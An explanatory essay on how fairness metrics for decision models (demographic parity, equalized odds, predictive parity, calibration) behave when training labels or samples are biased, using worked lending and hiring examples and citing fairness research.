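# Choosing a fairness metric when the bias in the data is unknown

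## What do fairness metrics measure, and what do they take for granted?

A fairness metric is a number that measures how differently a decision system treats groups of people. The system is usually a statistical model that uses what an organisation knows about a person to estimate how likely some outcome is, then turns the estimate into a yes or a no. Lenders use such models to decide who gets a loan, employers use them to screen applicants, and courts use them to judge whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. The groups are typically those that discrimination law protects, such as races or sexes. A simple metric is the gap between the share of men and the share of women whom the model accepts.

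In the textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan trace criteria similar to today's fairness metrics to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers in educational testing argued over whether tests were fair to Black students. Interest revived around 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants in the United States, was biased against Black defendants. The new field grew so quickly that Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, called its terminology "wildly inconsistent". Despite the different names, most of the common metrics are calculated from one table of counts. If those counts were collected in a skewed way, the metric can be wrong even when the arithmetic is right.

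### One lender, one table

Suppose a lender checks a new model before using it by running it on 2,000 past borrowers whose loans have ended, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. The lender can then compare the model's decision for each borrower with whether they repaid. The confusion matrix is a table with one cell for each of the four combinations of decision and outcome. A true positive (TP) is a borrower who repaid and whom the model accepts, and a false negative (FN) is one who repaid but whom the model rejects. A false positive (FP) is a borrower who did not repay but whom the model accepts, and a true negative (TN) is one who did not repay and whom the model rejects.

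| | Formula | Group A | Group B | Uses labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid, model accepts | TP | 480 | 320 | |
| Repaid, model rejects | FN | 120 | 80 | |
| Did not repay, model accepts | FP | 80 | 120 | |
| Did not repay, model rejects | TN | 320 | 480 | |
| Acceptance rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 56% | 44% | No |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 20% | Yes |
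| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 85.7% | 72.7% | Yes |

A label is the outcome recorded for a person, here "repaid" or "did not repay". In this table, "positive" means the good outcome. Models that predict default or reoffending usually treat the bad outcome as positive, which swaps the meanings of "false positive" and "false negative". Barocas and colleagues call this a frequent source of confusion.

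The two groups also differ in their base rate, the share of a group that truly has the outcome. If the file is right, the base rate is 60% in group A and 40% in group B. Base rates differ in many ordinary settings. High blood pressure, for example, is more common at age seventy than at twenty.

**Demographic parity**, or statistical parity, compares acceptance rates between groups. Here the difference is 56% − 44% = 12 percentage points and the ratio is 44 / 56 = 0.79, while parity would give a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1. The lender could compute either figure without knowing whether anyone repaid.

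That is convenient, but it is also the metric's main weakness. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a lender could accept creditworthy people in one group and unqualified people in the other and still satisfy demographic parity, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group. A perfect model fails the metric whenever base rates differ. If the lender's model accepted exactly those who repaid, it would accept 60% of group A and 40% of group B, a ratio of 0.67, which is worse than the ratio for the flawed model in the table.

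Hardt and colleagues proposed two alternatives that a perfect model always passes. **Equal opportunity** looks only at people who repaid, and asks whether the model accepts the same share of them in each group:

TPR in group A − TPR in group B = 0

where TPR is the true positive rate. **Equalized odds** adds the same demand for the false positive rate (FPR), so it also covers people who did not repay. To get a single number out of two gaps, the open-source toolkit Fairlearn takes the larger one, according to Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*. The lender's model scores zero on both metrics. Both need labels.

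**Predictive parity** requires that the same share of accepted applicants repay in each group. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV), and here it is 13 points lower for group B. A loan officer who knew this would have some reason to trust the model's acceptances less for applicants from group B.

**Calibration across groups** applies to the score underneath the decision. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines it as the requirement that, for every score s,

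P(repays | score s, group A) = P(repays | score s, group B)

Barocas and colleagues give a stricter version, in which the shared probability must also equal the score, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 repay. Like predictive parity, calibration needs labels, but a model can have one without the other. Suppose that in both groups 90% of high scorers and 60% of middling scorers repay, and that the lender accepts 400 high and middling scorers from each group. If 300 of those accepted from group A are high scorers, but only 100 of those from group B are, then 82.5% of the people accepted from group A repay, compared with 67.5% from group B. Predictive parity fails even though each score level has the same repayment rate in both groups.

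A model trained only for accuracy will usually end up roughly calibrated in each group, provided it can work out group membership from its inputs. Barocas and colleagues trained a standard model to predict income from US census data, with no fairness adjustment, and found it close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence that anybody attended to fairness.

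### A pass mark

Someone still has to decide how large a gap between groups to tolerate. The best-known threshold is the four-fifths rule, from the hiring guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024). The agency has scheduled the guidelines' interpretive parts for rescission in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The rule divides each group's acceptance rate by the highest group's rate, and a result below 0.8 is a warning. The lender's ratio of 0.79 is just below that threshold. Four-fifths of 56% is 44.8%, so eight more acceptances in group B would be enough to avoid the warning.

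A ratio and a difference can also rank models differently. Acceptance rates of 5% and 7% differ by two points but fail the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.71, while rates of 75% and 90% differ by fifteen points and pass, with a ratio of 0.83. Fairlearn says the threshold has no validity outside US employment law, which seems right if validity means having a reason to choose 0.8 over another number.

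Small samples add a further problem. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the standard practice as computing one number on a test set and comparing it with a fixed threshold, and argues that this flags noise in small groups. For example, the lender's ratio of 0.79 could come from accepting 14 of 25 people in one group and 11 of 25 in the other. If the model's underlying acceptance rate were 50% in both groups, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more acceptances in nearly half of such samples. With 1,000 people in each group, chance would not plausibly explain the same 12-point gap.

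### Why one model cannot pass everything

The lender's model has equal error rates but fails demographic parity and predictive parity, and no tuning would let it pass all three. Chouldechova shows why with an identity that holds in any confusion matrix, where p is the base rate:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

If two groups share the same PPV and TPR but differ in their base rate p, their false positive rates must differ, except in degenerate cases such as a model that never accepts anyone who fails to repay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a counterpart for scores. Calibration within each group, equal average scores among those who have the outcome, and equal average scores among those who do not can all hold only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Approximately satisfying all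 three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. Demographic parity also conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ. The acceptance rate equals p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, so groups with equal error rates and different base rates get different acceptance rates, unless the model accepts good and bad borrowers equally often and is therefore useless.

The COMPAS dispute was a conflict between two fairness metrics. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the score satisfied predictive parity. Both were correct about the numbers. In the data Chouldechova analysed, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a score with predictive parity was bound to have unequal error rates. Later work,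 such as Benger and Ligett's *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, relaxes the criteria, but somebody still has to choose a metric. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) describe that choice as partly philosophical.

### Labels and samples

So far we have treated the lender's file as fact, which requires two assumptions, one about the labels and one about the people.

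The recorded label is the outcome written in the data, and the true label is the outcome one cares about. In lending, the two can easily differ. Barocas and colleagues analyze Federal Reserve data on 174,047 people in which the recorded outcome is whether someone fell at least 90 days behind on any account, or acquired a public record item or a new collection account. A lender would rather know whether the person will default on a particular loan, and even "default" has no single definition.

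Label bias is a mismatch between recorded and true labels that depends on group. Arrest records are a familiar example. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have reoffended. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, the records distort the comparison between the groups. Chouldechova calls this a key limitation of the COMPAS analysis, and it also applies to the 51% and the 39%.

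Selection bias arises when the people in the data differ from the people the organisation will use the model on, and the difference depends on group. The lender's 2,000 borrowers were all approved for loans. If past loan officers demanded more of applicants from group B, the group B borrowers in the file are probably more reliable than next year's group B applicants. Job applications have the same problem, and the EEOC guidelines allow for it. An employer may have discouraged women from applying, in which case the selection rate covers only those who applied anyway, or a recruiting drive may have attracted an unusual pool of candidates.

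Every metric in the table depends on who is in the sample. Demographic parity compares acceptance rates within the sample and doesn't need labels. The other metrics also depend on the labels. According to Fairlearn, equalized odds assumes that the label is a good measurement, while demographic parity makes most sense when the data misrepresent the world or accurately represent an unjust one. Which metric is informative therefore depends on which bias the data contain.

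### False passes and false alarms

A false pass occurs when a model meets a fairness standard on the available data but would fail the same standard on true labels and the real population. Suppose the lender's file lists 100 group B borrowers as not having repaid because the lender credited their payments to the wrong accounts, and the model rejects all 100. Group B then has 500 true repayers, of whom the model accepts 320. Its real true positive rate is 64%, against 80% in group A, so the real gap is 16 points, although the lender's check shows a gap of zero.

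A false alarm is the opposite mistake, and it has two possible causes. The first is bad data. Suppose the counts in the table are true, but the file wrongly records 100 of group B's rejected non-payers as having repaid. The check would then show 64% against 80%, and the lender would start repairing a model that already met the standard. The second cause is a metric that requires an equality that doesn't fit the true base rates, which can happen even when the data are correct. If the true repayment rates are 60% and 40%, the lender's model triggers the four-fifths warning for this reason, and a perfect model would trigger it too. People can reasonably disagree about this second case, since someone who thinks the difference in repayment itself comes from past injustice may want the warning.

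The lender cannot tell from its own table which of these situations it is in, because the same eight counts can come from an accurate file or from one with 100 misplaced payments. As Hardt and colleagues stress, metrics of this type depend only on the joint statistics of decision, group and outcome, so they have the same values in both cases.

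## Why does choosing a metric depend on knowing the bias?

The lender would distrust any metric that uses repayment labels if it knew that its clerks had misplaced group B's payments, but it could use those metrics with some confidence if it knew that the file was accurate. Hinnefeld, Cooman and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, call the choice of metric a "chicken-and-egg problem". The bias in the data determines which metric is appropriate, but finding the bias requires a way to measure it.

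One example is a set of school records that uses suspensions as the label for misbehaviour. Schools suspend Black and Latino children more often than white children for similar behaviour, so the label is biased. An analyst who has only the suspension records sees a gap between groups, but cannot tell how much of it comes from behaviour and how much from unequal punishment. Comparing a model's error rates across groups doesn't help, because the analyst would be counting errors against the same biased label.

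### One file, three histories

A hypothetical employer has a file on 2,000 past applicants, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. The file lists 500 people in group A and 300 in group B as qualified, and the employer's model accepts exactly those 800. Measured against the file's labels, both groups have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero, so the model passes equalized odds. It fails demographic parity because the acceptance rates are 50% and 30%, a ratio of 0.6.

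Suppose the records for group A are accurate and complete. At least three histories could lie behind the records for group B.

If the record is accurate, 30% of group B is qualified, the model makes no mistakes, and it may be fair even though it fails demographic parity.

The labels may be wrong. Suppose 500 people in group B were qualified, but past assessors marked 200 of them as unqualified because they had foreign diplomas. The model has learned to do the same and accepts only the other 300. Its true positive rate, measured against actual qualifications, is 60% in group B and 100% in group A. It passed equalized odds only because the test used the assessors' labels.

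Some applicants may be missing from the data. Suppose every label is right, but group B really had 1,400 applicants, 700 of them qualified. The file contains all 700 unqualified applicants but only 300 of the qualified ones, because a recruitment agency handled the other 400 and kept their papers. If the model also judges those 400 correctly, it accepts half of group B, the same share as in group A.

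| Group B | Accurate record | Wrong labels | Missing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real number of applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Truly qualified | 300 | 500 | 700 |
| Model accepts | 300 | 300 | 700 |
| Real true positive rate (group A: 100%) | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Real acceptance rate (group A: 50%) | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Pass on equalized odds | Correct | False pass | Correct |
| Failure on demographic parity | Possible false alarm | Justified warning | False alarm |

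The file is the same in all three cases, so any metric the employer computes from it is the same too. Collecting more records in the same way would only give a more precise estimate of the same 50% and 30%.

Researchers can avoid this problem by making data for which they know the truth, but an employer has no true labels to consult. Hinnefeld and colleagues added known biases to a dataset and tested six metrics on it. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) simulates eight rounds of lending and computes every fairness metric on true repayment rather than the possibly biased label. Even then, no single decision method was best, because the right one depended on the structure of the bias.

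### Two separate errors

If the record is accurate, the employer could err by requiring equal acceptance rates from groups with different base rates, as the lender's four-fifths check did. Hinnefeld and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, which is far more common in women than in men. Changing the metric would remove this kind of false alarm, but improving the data would not. Ferrara similarly argues that in rankings of job candidates, demographic parity can flag a gap that comes from a relevant feature such as education, and that closing the gap may make the ranking less useful.

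A different error occurs when a suitable metric gives a wrong answer because the data are distorted. The employer with wrong labels is right to measure equal opportunity, and would find a 40-point gap if it had the true labels. The employer with missing applicants could reasonably use demographic parity, since its two groups are equally qualified, but the missing applicants make the result wrong.

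*AI Biases as Asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2024) draws a related distinction between "error biases", in which a model departs from reality, and "inequality biases", in which it treats groups differently. A model can have one without the other, and the paper argues that unequal treatment is not always unfair. The employer's model treats the groups unequally whether or not the record is accurate, but it makes errors only if the labels are wrong.

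In image segmentation, a model outlines an object in an image, such as a bone, and researchers measure how well the outline overlaps with a reference outline. Researchers can sometimes score the same model against two sets of reference outlines, which gives direct evidence of how biased labels affect an otherwise suitable metric. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) compares scores against biased outlines with scores against more trustworthy ones, and calls the distortion in the scores the "biased ruler" effect.

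Biased labels can make the measured gap between groups larger or smaller than the true gap. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes an experiment on celebrity photographs with deliberately corrupted reference outlines. Raising the corruption setting from 50% to 75% lowered the measured gap from 11.4% to 10.0% but raised the true gap from 5.5% to 17.0%. A developer who saw only the measured gap would have thought the model was becoming fairer.

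A distorted record can also make a result look more certain than it is. In *False Confidence* (2026), researchers scored one model's outlines of the neck bones in 76 images twice, first against experts' outlines and then against another model's. When the same outlines were scored against the other model's, the gap between age groups shrank but became statistically significant. The two models had been trained partly on the same expert labels, so their outlines matched too consistently, and most of the random variation that had hidden the gap disappeared.

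### Trusting the record or assuming equality

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) argue that most proposals for fair algorithms make an assumption about the data, usually without stating it. They separate the "construct space", the qualities on which one would like to base a decision, from the "observed space", the measurements. A university might want to know how determined an applicant is, but have only a questionnaire score. Nobody can observe the construct space, so anyone reasoning about it has to assume something.

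"On the (Im)possibility of Fairness" describes two assumptions about how measurements relate to the qualities they are meant to capture, and calls them worldviews. "What you see is what you get" means that the measurements closely match the underlying qualities. "We're all equal" means that the groups have almost the same distribution of those qualities, so a large gap in the measurements must have another cause.

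Friedler and colleagues conclude that no single decision procedure is right under both worldviews. Suppose two groups differ in ability, but their records exaggerate the difference. A university that treats applicants with similar records similarly will give the lower-scoring group worse decisions than its ability warrants, and one that equalizes admission rates will do the same to the higher-scoring group.

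Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, connect the worldviews to particular metrics. They ask whether a model shows "disparity amplification", meaning that the gap in acceptance rates is larger than the gap in true qualification. If the groups are truly equal, any gap in acceptance is amplification, so demographic parity is the right test. If the record is accurate, equalized odds is enough to prevent amplification. The reason follows from the formula for the acceptance rate in the previous section. When two groups share the same error rates,

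gap in acceptance rates = gap in base rates × (TPR − FPR)

and the term in brackets cannot exceed 1. However, the proof works only if the base rates in the formula are the true ones. The employer with wrong labels has a 20-point gap in acceptance and no gap in true qualification, even though its model passes equalized odds on the file.

Demographic parity limits a model's accuracy when the groups really do differ. Yeom and Tschantz prove that accuracy, averaged over the two groups, can be at most 1 minus half the true gap. If the employer's record is accurate, the limit is 90%. The employer could reach that limit by accepting 200 unqualified people from group B, which leaves accuracy at 100% in group A and lowers it to 80% in group B.

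Predictive parity does not limit amplification under either worldview. The employer could accept 990 people from group A and 10 from group B, and the model would pass as long as about half of those accepted from each group were qualified. This is a good reason not to rely on predictive parity alone, though it can still help someone interpret an acceptance.

Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either worldview is often exactly true, and propose a range of positions between them. In their test, α is the share of the recorded gap that is real, between 0 and 1, and a model passes if its gap in acceptance is no more than α times the recorded gap. An employer who believes that half of the 20-point gap is real would set α at 0.5 and allow a gap of 10 points, so the model would fail. This is more realistic than choosing between the extremes, and the employer has to state a belief that would otherwise stay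 hidden. But the employer still needs information from outside the file to set α.

The choice between worldviews does not cover the case of missing people. Every recorded label is right and the two groups are equally qualified, so both worldviews are true of the full set of applicants. The metrics still disagree because the file leaves out 400 people. An employer therefore needs a separate assumption about which applicants ended up in the file.

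### Working back to a fair world

*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical fair world in which some fairness criterion holds, and a biasing process that turns it into the data people have. The goal is a model that would be accurate in the fair world. To build one, the analyst has to assume what was fair in that world and how the data became biased.

Favier and colleagues consider two possibilities for the fair world. In the first, "statistical parity", groups have equal base rates, which corresponds to Friedler and colleagues' "we're all equal". Favier and colleagues instead use the name "We're All Equal" for the second, in which two people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label whatever their group. Two candidates with the same experience would have the same chance of being qualified, but one group could have more experience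 on average.

They also consider two biasing processes. In label bias, the record changes some people's labels, with a probability that depends only on their true label and their group. For each group,

recorded base rate = (1 − m) × true base rate + w × (1 − true base rate)

where m is the chance that the record lists a qualified person as unqualified, and w is the chance of the opposite mistake. For the employer with wrong labels, m is 200/500, or 0.4, and w is zero, so a true rate of 50% becomes a recorded rate of 30%.

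In selection bias, the labels are right, but a person's chance of entering the file depends on their true label and group. This multiplies the odds of being qualified by a constant:

recorded odds = true odds × (chance that a qualified person enters the file / chance that an unqualified person enters)

For the employer with missing applicants, the true odds of being qualified are 700 to 700. Each qualified person has a 3/7 chance of entering the file and every unqualified person enters it, so the file contains 300 qualified and 700 unqualified people, or odds of 3 to 7.

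Label bias and selection bias affect demographic parity differently. Under label bias, the file contains the same people as it would without the bias, so a model's acceptance gap is the same there as in reality. Selection bias changes who is in the file, and Favier and colleagues prove that a model which is fair in the fair world can then show a gap on the data. Closing that gap makes the model unfair. Suppose the employer with missing applicants accepts 200 more people from group B's file, all of them unqualified, to bring the rate up to 50%. In the full set of applicants, the model now accepts 900 of 1,400, or 64%, against 50% in group A.

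Even with label bias, equalizing acceptance rates is not enough, because the repair must also correct the labels of the right people, as Favier and colleagues point out. If the employer with wrong labels picked 200 more people at random from group B's 700 rejected applicants, it would find only about 57 of the 200 qualified people whom the assessors had overlooked. The acceptance rates would match, but about 143 offers would go to unqualified people while the same number of qualified people went without.

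Even if we assume a fair world with equal base rates, we still can't tell which group's labels are wrong. The true rate could be 50% in both groups, with assessors underrating group B, or 30% in both, with assessors wrongly passing 200 unqualified people from group A. In the second case the model does satisfy equal opportunity, because it accepts every qualified person in both groups, but its false positive rate is 29% in group A and zero in group B. Favier and colleagues find that whenever their assumptions fit a dataset, more than one biasing process could have produced it. Their conditions can sometimes rule out a combination of fair world and bias, but identifying the true process requires further information.

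The model also simplifies bias by assuming that, within a group, mistakes do not depend on people's other features. The employer's assessors, however, marked down people with foreign diplomas. Favier and colleagues acknowledge that, because of this assumption, their results may not describe real data perfectly.

### Metrics that a copy of the labels always passes

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias preservation in machine learning*, identify which metrics rely on the recorded labels by considering a model that reproduces those labels without error. They call a metric "bias preserving" if this model is certain to pass it and "bias transforming" if the model may fail. Equal opportunity, equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration are bias preserving, while demographic parity is bias transforming.

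They applied this test to the 20 metrics in a 2018 review by Verma and Rubin and counted 13 as bias preserving. Eleven qualify outright, and the other two qualify only if a model can predict perfectly without explicitly using the protected attribute, such as race or sex.

The employer's model is such a copy, so it passes equalized odds under all three histories. It would also pass if the assessors had assigned the labels by tossing coins. When a model copies its labels this closely, passing a bias-preserving metric provides no evidence about whether the labels are right. Most real models make mistakes, and for them these metrics show whether the model adds disparities to those already in the record. Wachter and colleagues recommend keeping the metrics for this purpose, and consider them sufficient where the labels are known exactly, as with a biopsy result.

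They focus on decisions in areas where inequality is known and unjustified. They argue that European Union law aims to reduce such inequality, not just to avoid adding to it, so an organisation that uses a bias-preserving metric there should be ready to justify the choice.

The names in this classification can mislead. Equalized odds preserves a real difference in qualification if the employer's record is accurate, and enforcing demographic parity creates a new inequality if people are missing from the data. The classification shows which metrics take the labels as given, but not whether the labels should be trusted.

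### The case against assuming equality

The assumption that "we're all equal" may be false. Groups can differ in age, schooling or experience, and when they do, a metric based on the assumption will produce false alarms. Friedler and colleagues also allow a moral reading, in which the groups may well differ but a decision-maker should treat them as equal because the difference comes from circumstances outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. The mathematics is the same on both readings, but evidence about applicants' qualifications could refute the factual claim but not the moral one.

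The relevant reading depends partly on the purpose of the decision. Friedler and colleagues describe a university that might want to admit the applicants with the highest achievement today, those with the greatest potential at birth, or similar shares of applicants from each social class. Someone could accept that test scores accurately measure present achievement but still consider them a poor guide to potential.

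The data will not settle this either. Suppose the employer's record is accurate, but only 30% of group B is qualified because its members went to worse schools. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls this historical bias and distinguishes it from measurement bias, in which the recorded value is wrong. In its experiments, the two biases produced very similar patterns in the observable data but needed different remedies. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) discusses a related example from Hardt and colleagues, in which two causal explanations produce identical statistics but have very different interpretations. People could therefore still disagree about the metric even if the labels were correct.

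The usual reply to the objection is that trusting the record also requires assumptions. It requires the factual assumption that the labels are accurate and the sample is representative, and often the moral assumption that outcomes shaped by past treatment are an acceptable basis for new decisions. Wachter and colleagues argue that copying past decisions is neutral only for someone satisfied with how people made them.

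This reply seems right, but it does not show that assuming equality is better. Wachter and colleagues themselves warn that blindly enforcing demographic parity in lending could lead to loans for people who cannot repay them, and so bankrupt more members of a disadvantaged group. Both worldviews need a defence in each case, and evidence can help with the factual part. The employer could have new assessors re-examine the applicants with foreign diplomas and ask the agency for the missing papers, but neither step would settle whether it should make allowances for worse schools.

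## What goes wrong when the labels are biased?

Wrong labels change which people an auditor counts as qualified, but not whom the model accepts. They therefore distort a fairness metric only to the extent that its formula depends on who is counted as qualified. The same number of wrong labels can leave a metric unchanged, make a fair model look unfair, or make an unfair model look fair, depending on which people are mislabeled.

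Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 applicants, 500 of them qualified. In each group, a model accepts 400 of the qualified applicants and 50 of the unqualified ones. On the true labels, it satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. But past assessors labeled group A correctly and marked 200 of group B's qualified applicants as unqualified.

### Random errors

If the assessors made these mistakes at random, the model accepted about 80% of the 200, as it did with qualified people generally. The auditor counts only 300 people in group B as qualified, and the model accepts 240 of them, so the measured true positive rate is still 80%. The auditor counts the other 700 as unqualified, and the model accepts 210 of them, of whom 50 really are unqualified and 160 are qualified. The measured false positive rate is therefore 30%, but the real one is 10%.

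The table compares this case with a second one, discussed below, in which a different model has learned the assessors' mistakes.

| | Group A | B, random errors: true | B, random errors: measured | B, learned errors: true | B, learned errors: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 45% | 45% | 45% | 29% | 29% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% | 48% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 30% | 10% | 7% |
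| Positive predictive value | 89% | 89% | 53% | 83% | 83% |

If the errors are random, the model correctly passes equal opportunity but wrongly fails equalized odds and predictive parity. These false alarms make the model look too lenient with group B, and an employer who responded by setting a higher standard for group B would hurt the people whom the assessors had already marked down.

The two error rates behave differently because random mistakes leave a smaller but still representative sample of qualified people, while they mix qualified people in with the unqualified. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give the general rule for random errors. The measured false positive rate is a weighted average of the two true rates:

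measured FPR = (share of the recorded unqualified who really are unqualified) × FPR + (share who are really qualified) × TPR

For group B this is 5/7 × 10% + 2/7 × 80% = 30%. A matching formula holds for the true positive rate, which does not change here because everyone recorded as qualified really is qualified.

Random label errors distort calibration. Sharma and Deshpande show that the previous section's formula for a group's recorded base rate also applies to people with any given features. In group B, where 40% of qualified people have the wrong label, the recorded chance of being qualified is therefore 60% of the true chance. If 70% of the people in group B with a score of 0.7 are qualified, only 42% will be recorded as qualified, and a well-calibrated model will seem to overrate the group. A model trained on the records could learn to give these people a score of 0.42 instead, and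 it would pass a calibration check against those records.

### When the model has learned the errors

Now suppose that the errors depend on whether a person has a foreign diploma, as they did for the employer in the previous section, and that a model trained on the assessors' labels rejects all 200 mislabelled people. It accepts 240 of the other 300 qualified people and 50 of the unqualified. The measured true positive rate is 80%, the same as in group A, but the real rate is 48%. Equal opportunity therefore appears to be satisfied despite a real gap of 32 points, and equalized odds shows a gap of only 3 points. Predictive parity is accurate here, but it covers only the people the model accepted, and the people harmed are among those it rejected. Demographic parity shows a gap of 16 points and is the only metric in the table that strongly indicates a problem.

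When assessors mislabel only qualified people, the distortion in the true positive rate is

measured TPR − true TPR = m × (acceptance rate of correctly labelled qualified people − acceptance rate of mislabelled qualified people)

In the random case, the bracket is 80% − 80%, so the distortion is zero. In the second case, the bracket is 80% − 0%, so the distortion is 0.4 × 80 = 32 points. If the model accepted mislabelled people more often than other qualified people, the measured rate would be too low and the auditor would get a false alarm. The distortion therefore depends on whether the label errors and the model's errors fall on the same people.

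An auditor usually cannot answer that from the error rate alone. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) points out that someone who knows exactly how often labels are wrong still cannot tell which individuals were mislabelled. Assessors could have mislabelled 40% of group B's qualified people in either case in the table, so knowing that figure does not tell the auditor which case applies.

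In lending, the overlap can arise from the way lenders collect labels. A lender sees whether people repay only if it lends to them, and has to estimate the outcome for everyone it rejects, so any label errors are among the rejected. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) derives the effect for each group:

measured TPR = true TPR × (true number of qualified people / recorded number of qualified people)

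For group B this gives 48% × 500/300 = 80%. The lender's true positive rate looks better as it wrongly rejects more people who are qualified and then wrongly records them as unqualified.

Demographic parity revealed the problem because the model accepted fewer people from group B. If the employer accepted 160 more people from the group, the acceptance rate would be 45% in both groups, and demographic parity would no longer reveal the problem. All 160 could be unqualified, since the model gives low scores to people with foreign diplomas. In that case, the model would accept 48% of group B's qualified people and 42% of its unqualified people. On the recorded labels, it would accept 240 of the 300 people recorded as qualified and 210 of the 700 recorded as unqualified, which are the same numbers as in the table for random errors. None of these metrics can therefore distinguish this unfair model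 from the fair one in the random-error case.

### Labels that flatter the advantaged group

Assessors can also be too generous. Suppose group B's labels are right, but assessors picked 200 of group A's 500 unqualified people at random and marked them as qualified. The original model accepts 20 of these 200. The auditor now counts 700 qualified people in group A, of whom the model accepts 420, and 300 unqualified people, of whom it accepts 30. The measured false positive rate is still 10%, but the measured true positive rate has dropped from 80% to 60%.

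Generous labels reverse which error rate the auditor can trust. They count some unqualified people as qualified, which distorts the true positive rate, whereas harsh labels distort the false positive rate by counting some qualified people as unqualified. The false alarm is again misleading, because group A appears to be disadvantaged even though it benefited from the assessors' generosity.

A model can also learn to repeat the assessors' generous errors. Suppose it accepted all 200 of the unqualified people whom the assessors had wrongly passed, and 30 of the other 300 unqualified people. Its measured false positive rate would be 10% (30 of 300), but its true rate would be 46% (230 of 500). The measured rate is therefore reliable here only if the generous errors are unrelated to the model's decisions.

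When some qualified people are recorded as unqualified and some unqualified people as qualified, neither the true positive rate nor the false positive rate is reliable, even if the errors are random. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) gives an example in which group A's labels are correct and a quarter of group B's are wrong. The most accurate model with equal true positive rates on the recorded labels accepts half of the people recorded as qualified in each group. On the true labels, it accepts two-thirds of the qualified people in group B but only half of those in group A. Without the constraint, a perfect model was available for each group.

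### Training under a fairness constraint

Developers often use a fairness metric as a constraint as well as a test, looking for the most accurate or profitable model that satisfies it. A model trained this way on biased data satisfies the metric on that data because it was trained to, but it may violate the metric on unbiased data.

*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) studies when this happens. In the model, a firm sees one score for each applicant, and applicants with higher scores are more likely to be qualified. The firm gains from accepting a qualified person and loses from accepting an unqualified one. It sets a cut-off score for each group to maximize its expected payoff while keeping acceptance rates, true positive rates or false positive rates equal across groups. The firm chooses the cut-offs using biased data, and Liao and Naghizadeh then apply them to correct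 data.

They consider three kinds of error:

- A past decision-maker marked some qualified members of the disadvantaged group as unqualified, with the same probability at every score.
- A past decision-maker marked some unqualified members of the advantaged group as qualified, again with the same probability at every score.
- The scores themselves are wrong, and make members of the disadvantaged group look less likely to be qualified than they are.

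With the first error, the firm's cut-offs still satisfy demographic parity and equal opportunity on true data, but no longer equalize false positive rates. As in the worked example, the errors change the distribution of scores among people recorded as unqualified, but not the distribution among people recorded as qualified or the number of applicants at each score. For example, to bring group B's measured false positive rate down from 30% to 10%, a firm might accept only 150 of its 500 qualified people and 10 of its 500 unqualified people. The measured rates would then be equal, but the true false positive rates would be 10% in group A and 2% in group B.

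The errors can still do harm when the firm satisfies a fairness constraint. An unconstrained firm raises the cut-off only for the disadvantaged group, but under any of the three constraints it raises the cut-offs for both groups, because the constraint links them. The firm therefore satisfies demographic parity and equal opportunity at higher cut-offs, which exclude some qualified people from both groups and lower its payoff. Liao and Naghizadeh also prove that when few members of the disadvantaged group are qualified, a small amount of this bias moves that group's cut-off more under demographic parity than under equal opportunity.

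Under the second error, demographic parity and equal false positive rates still hold, but equal opportunity generally does not. Demographic parity is therefore the only one of the three that holds under both kinds of label error.

When the scores are wrong, none of the three metrics is guaranteed to hold. Equal opportunity still holds if the errors affect only unqualified people's scores, and equal false positive rates still hold if the errors affect only qualified people's scores. Demographic parity can fail even though it uses no labels, because a cut-off that accepts 45% of people when their scores are understated will accept more of them once the scores are correct. This happens only if the firm measures scores correctly when it uses the model. If it still understated them in the same way, the acceptance rates would stay where the firm had set them.

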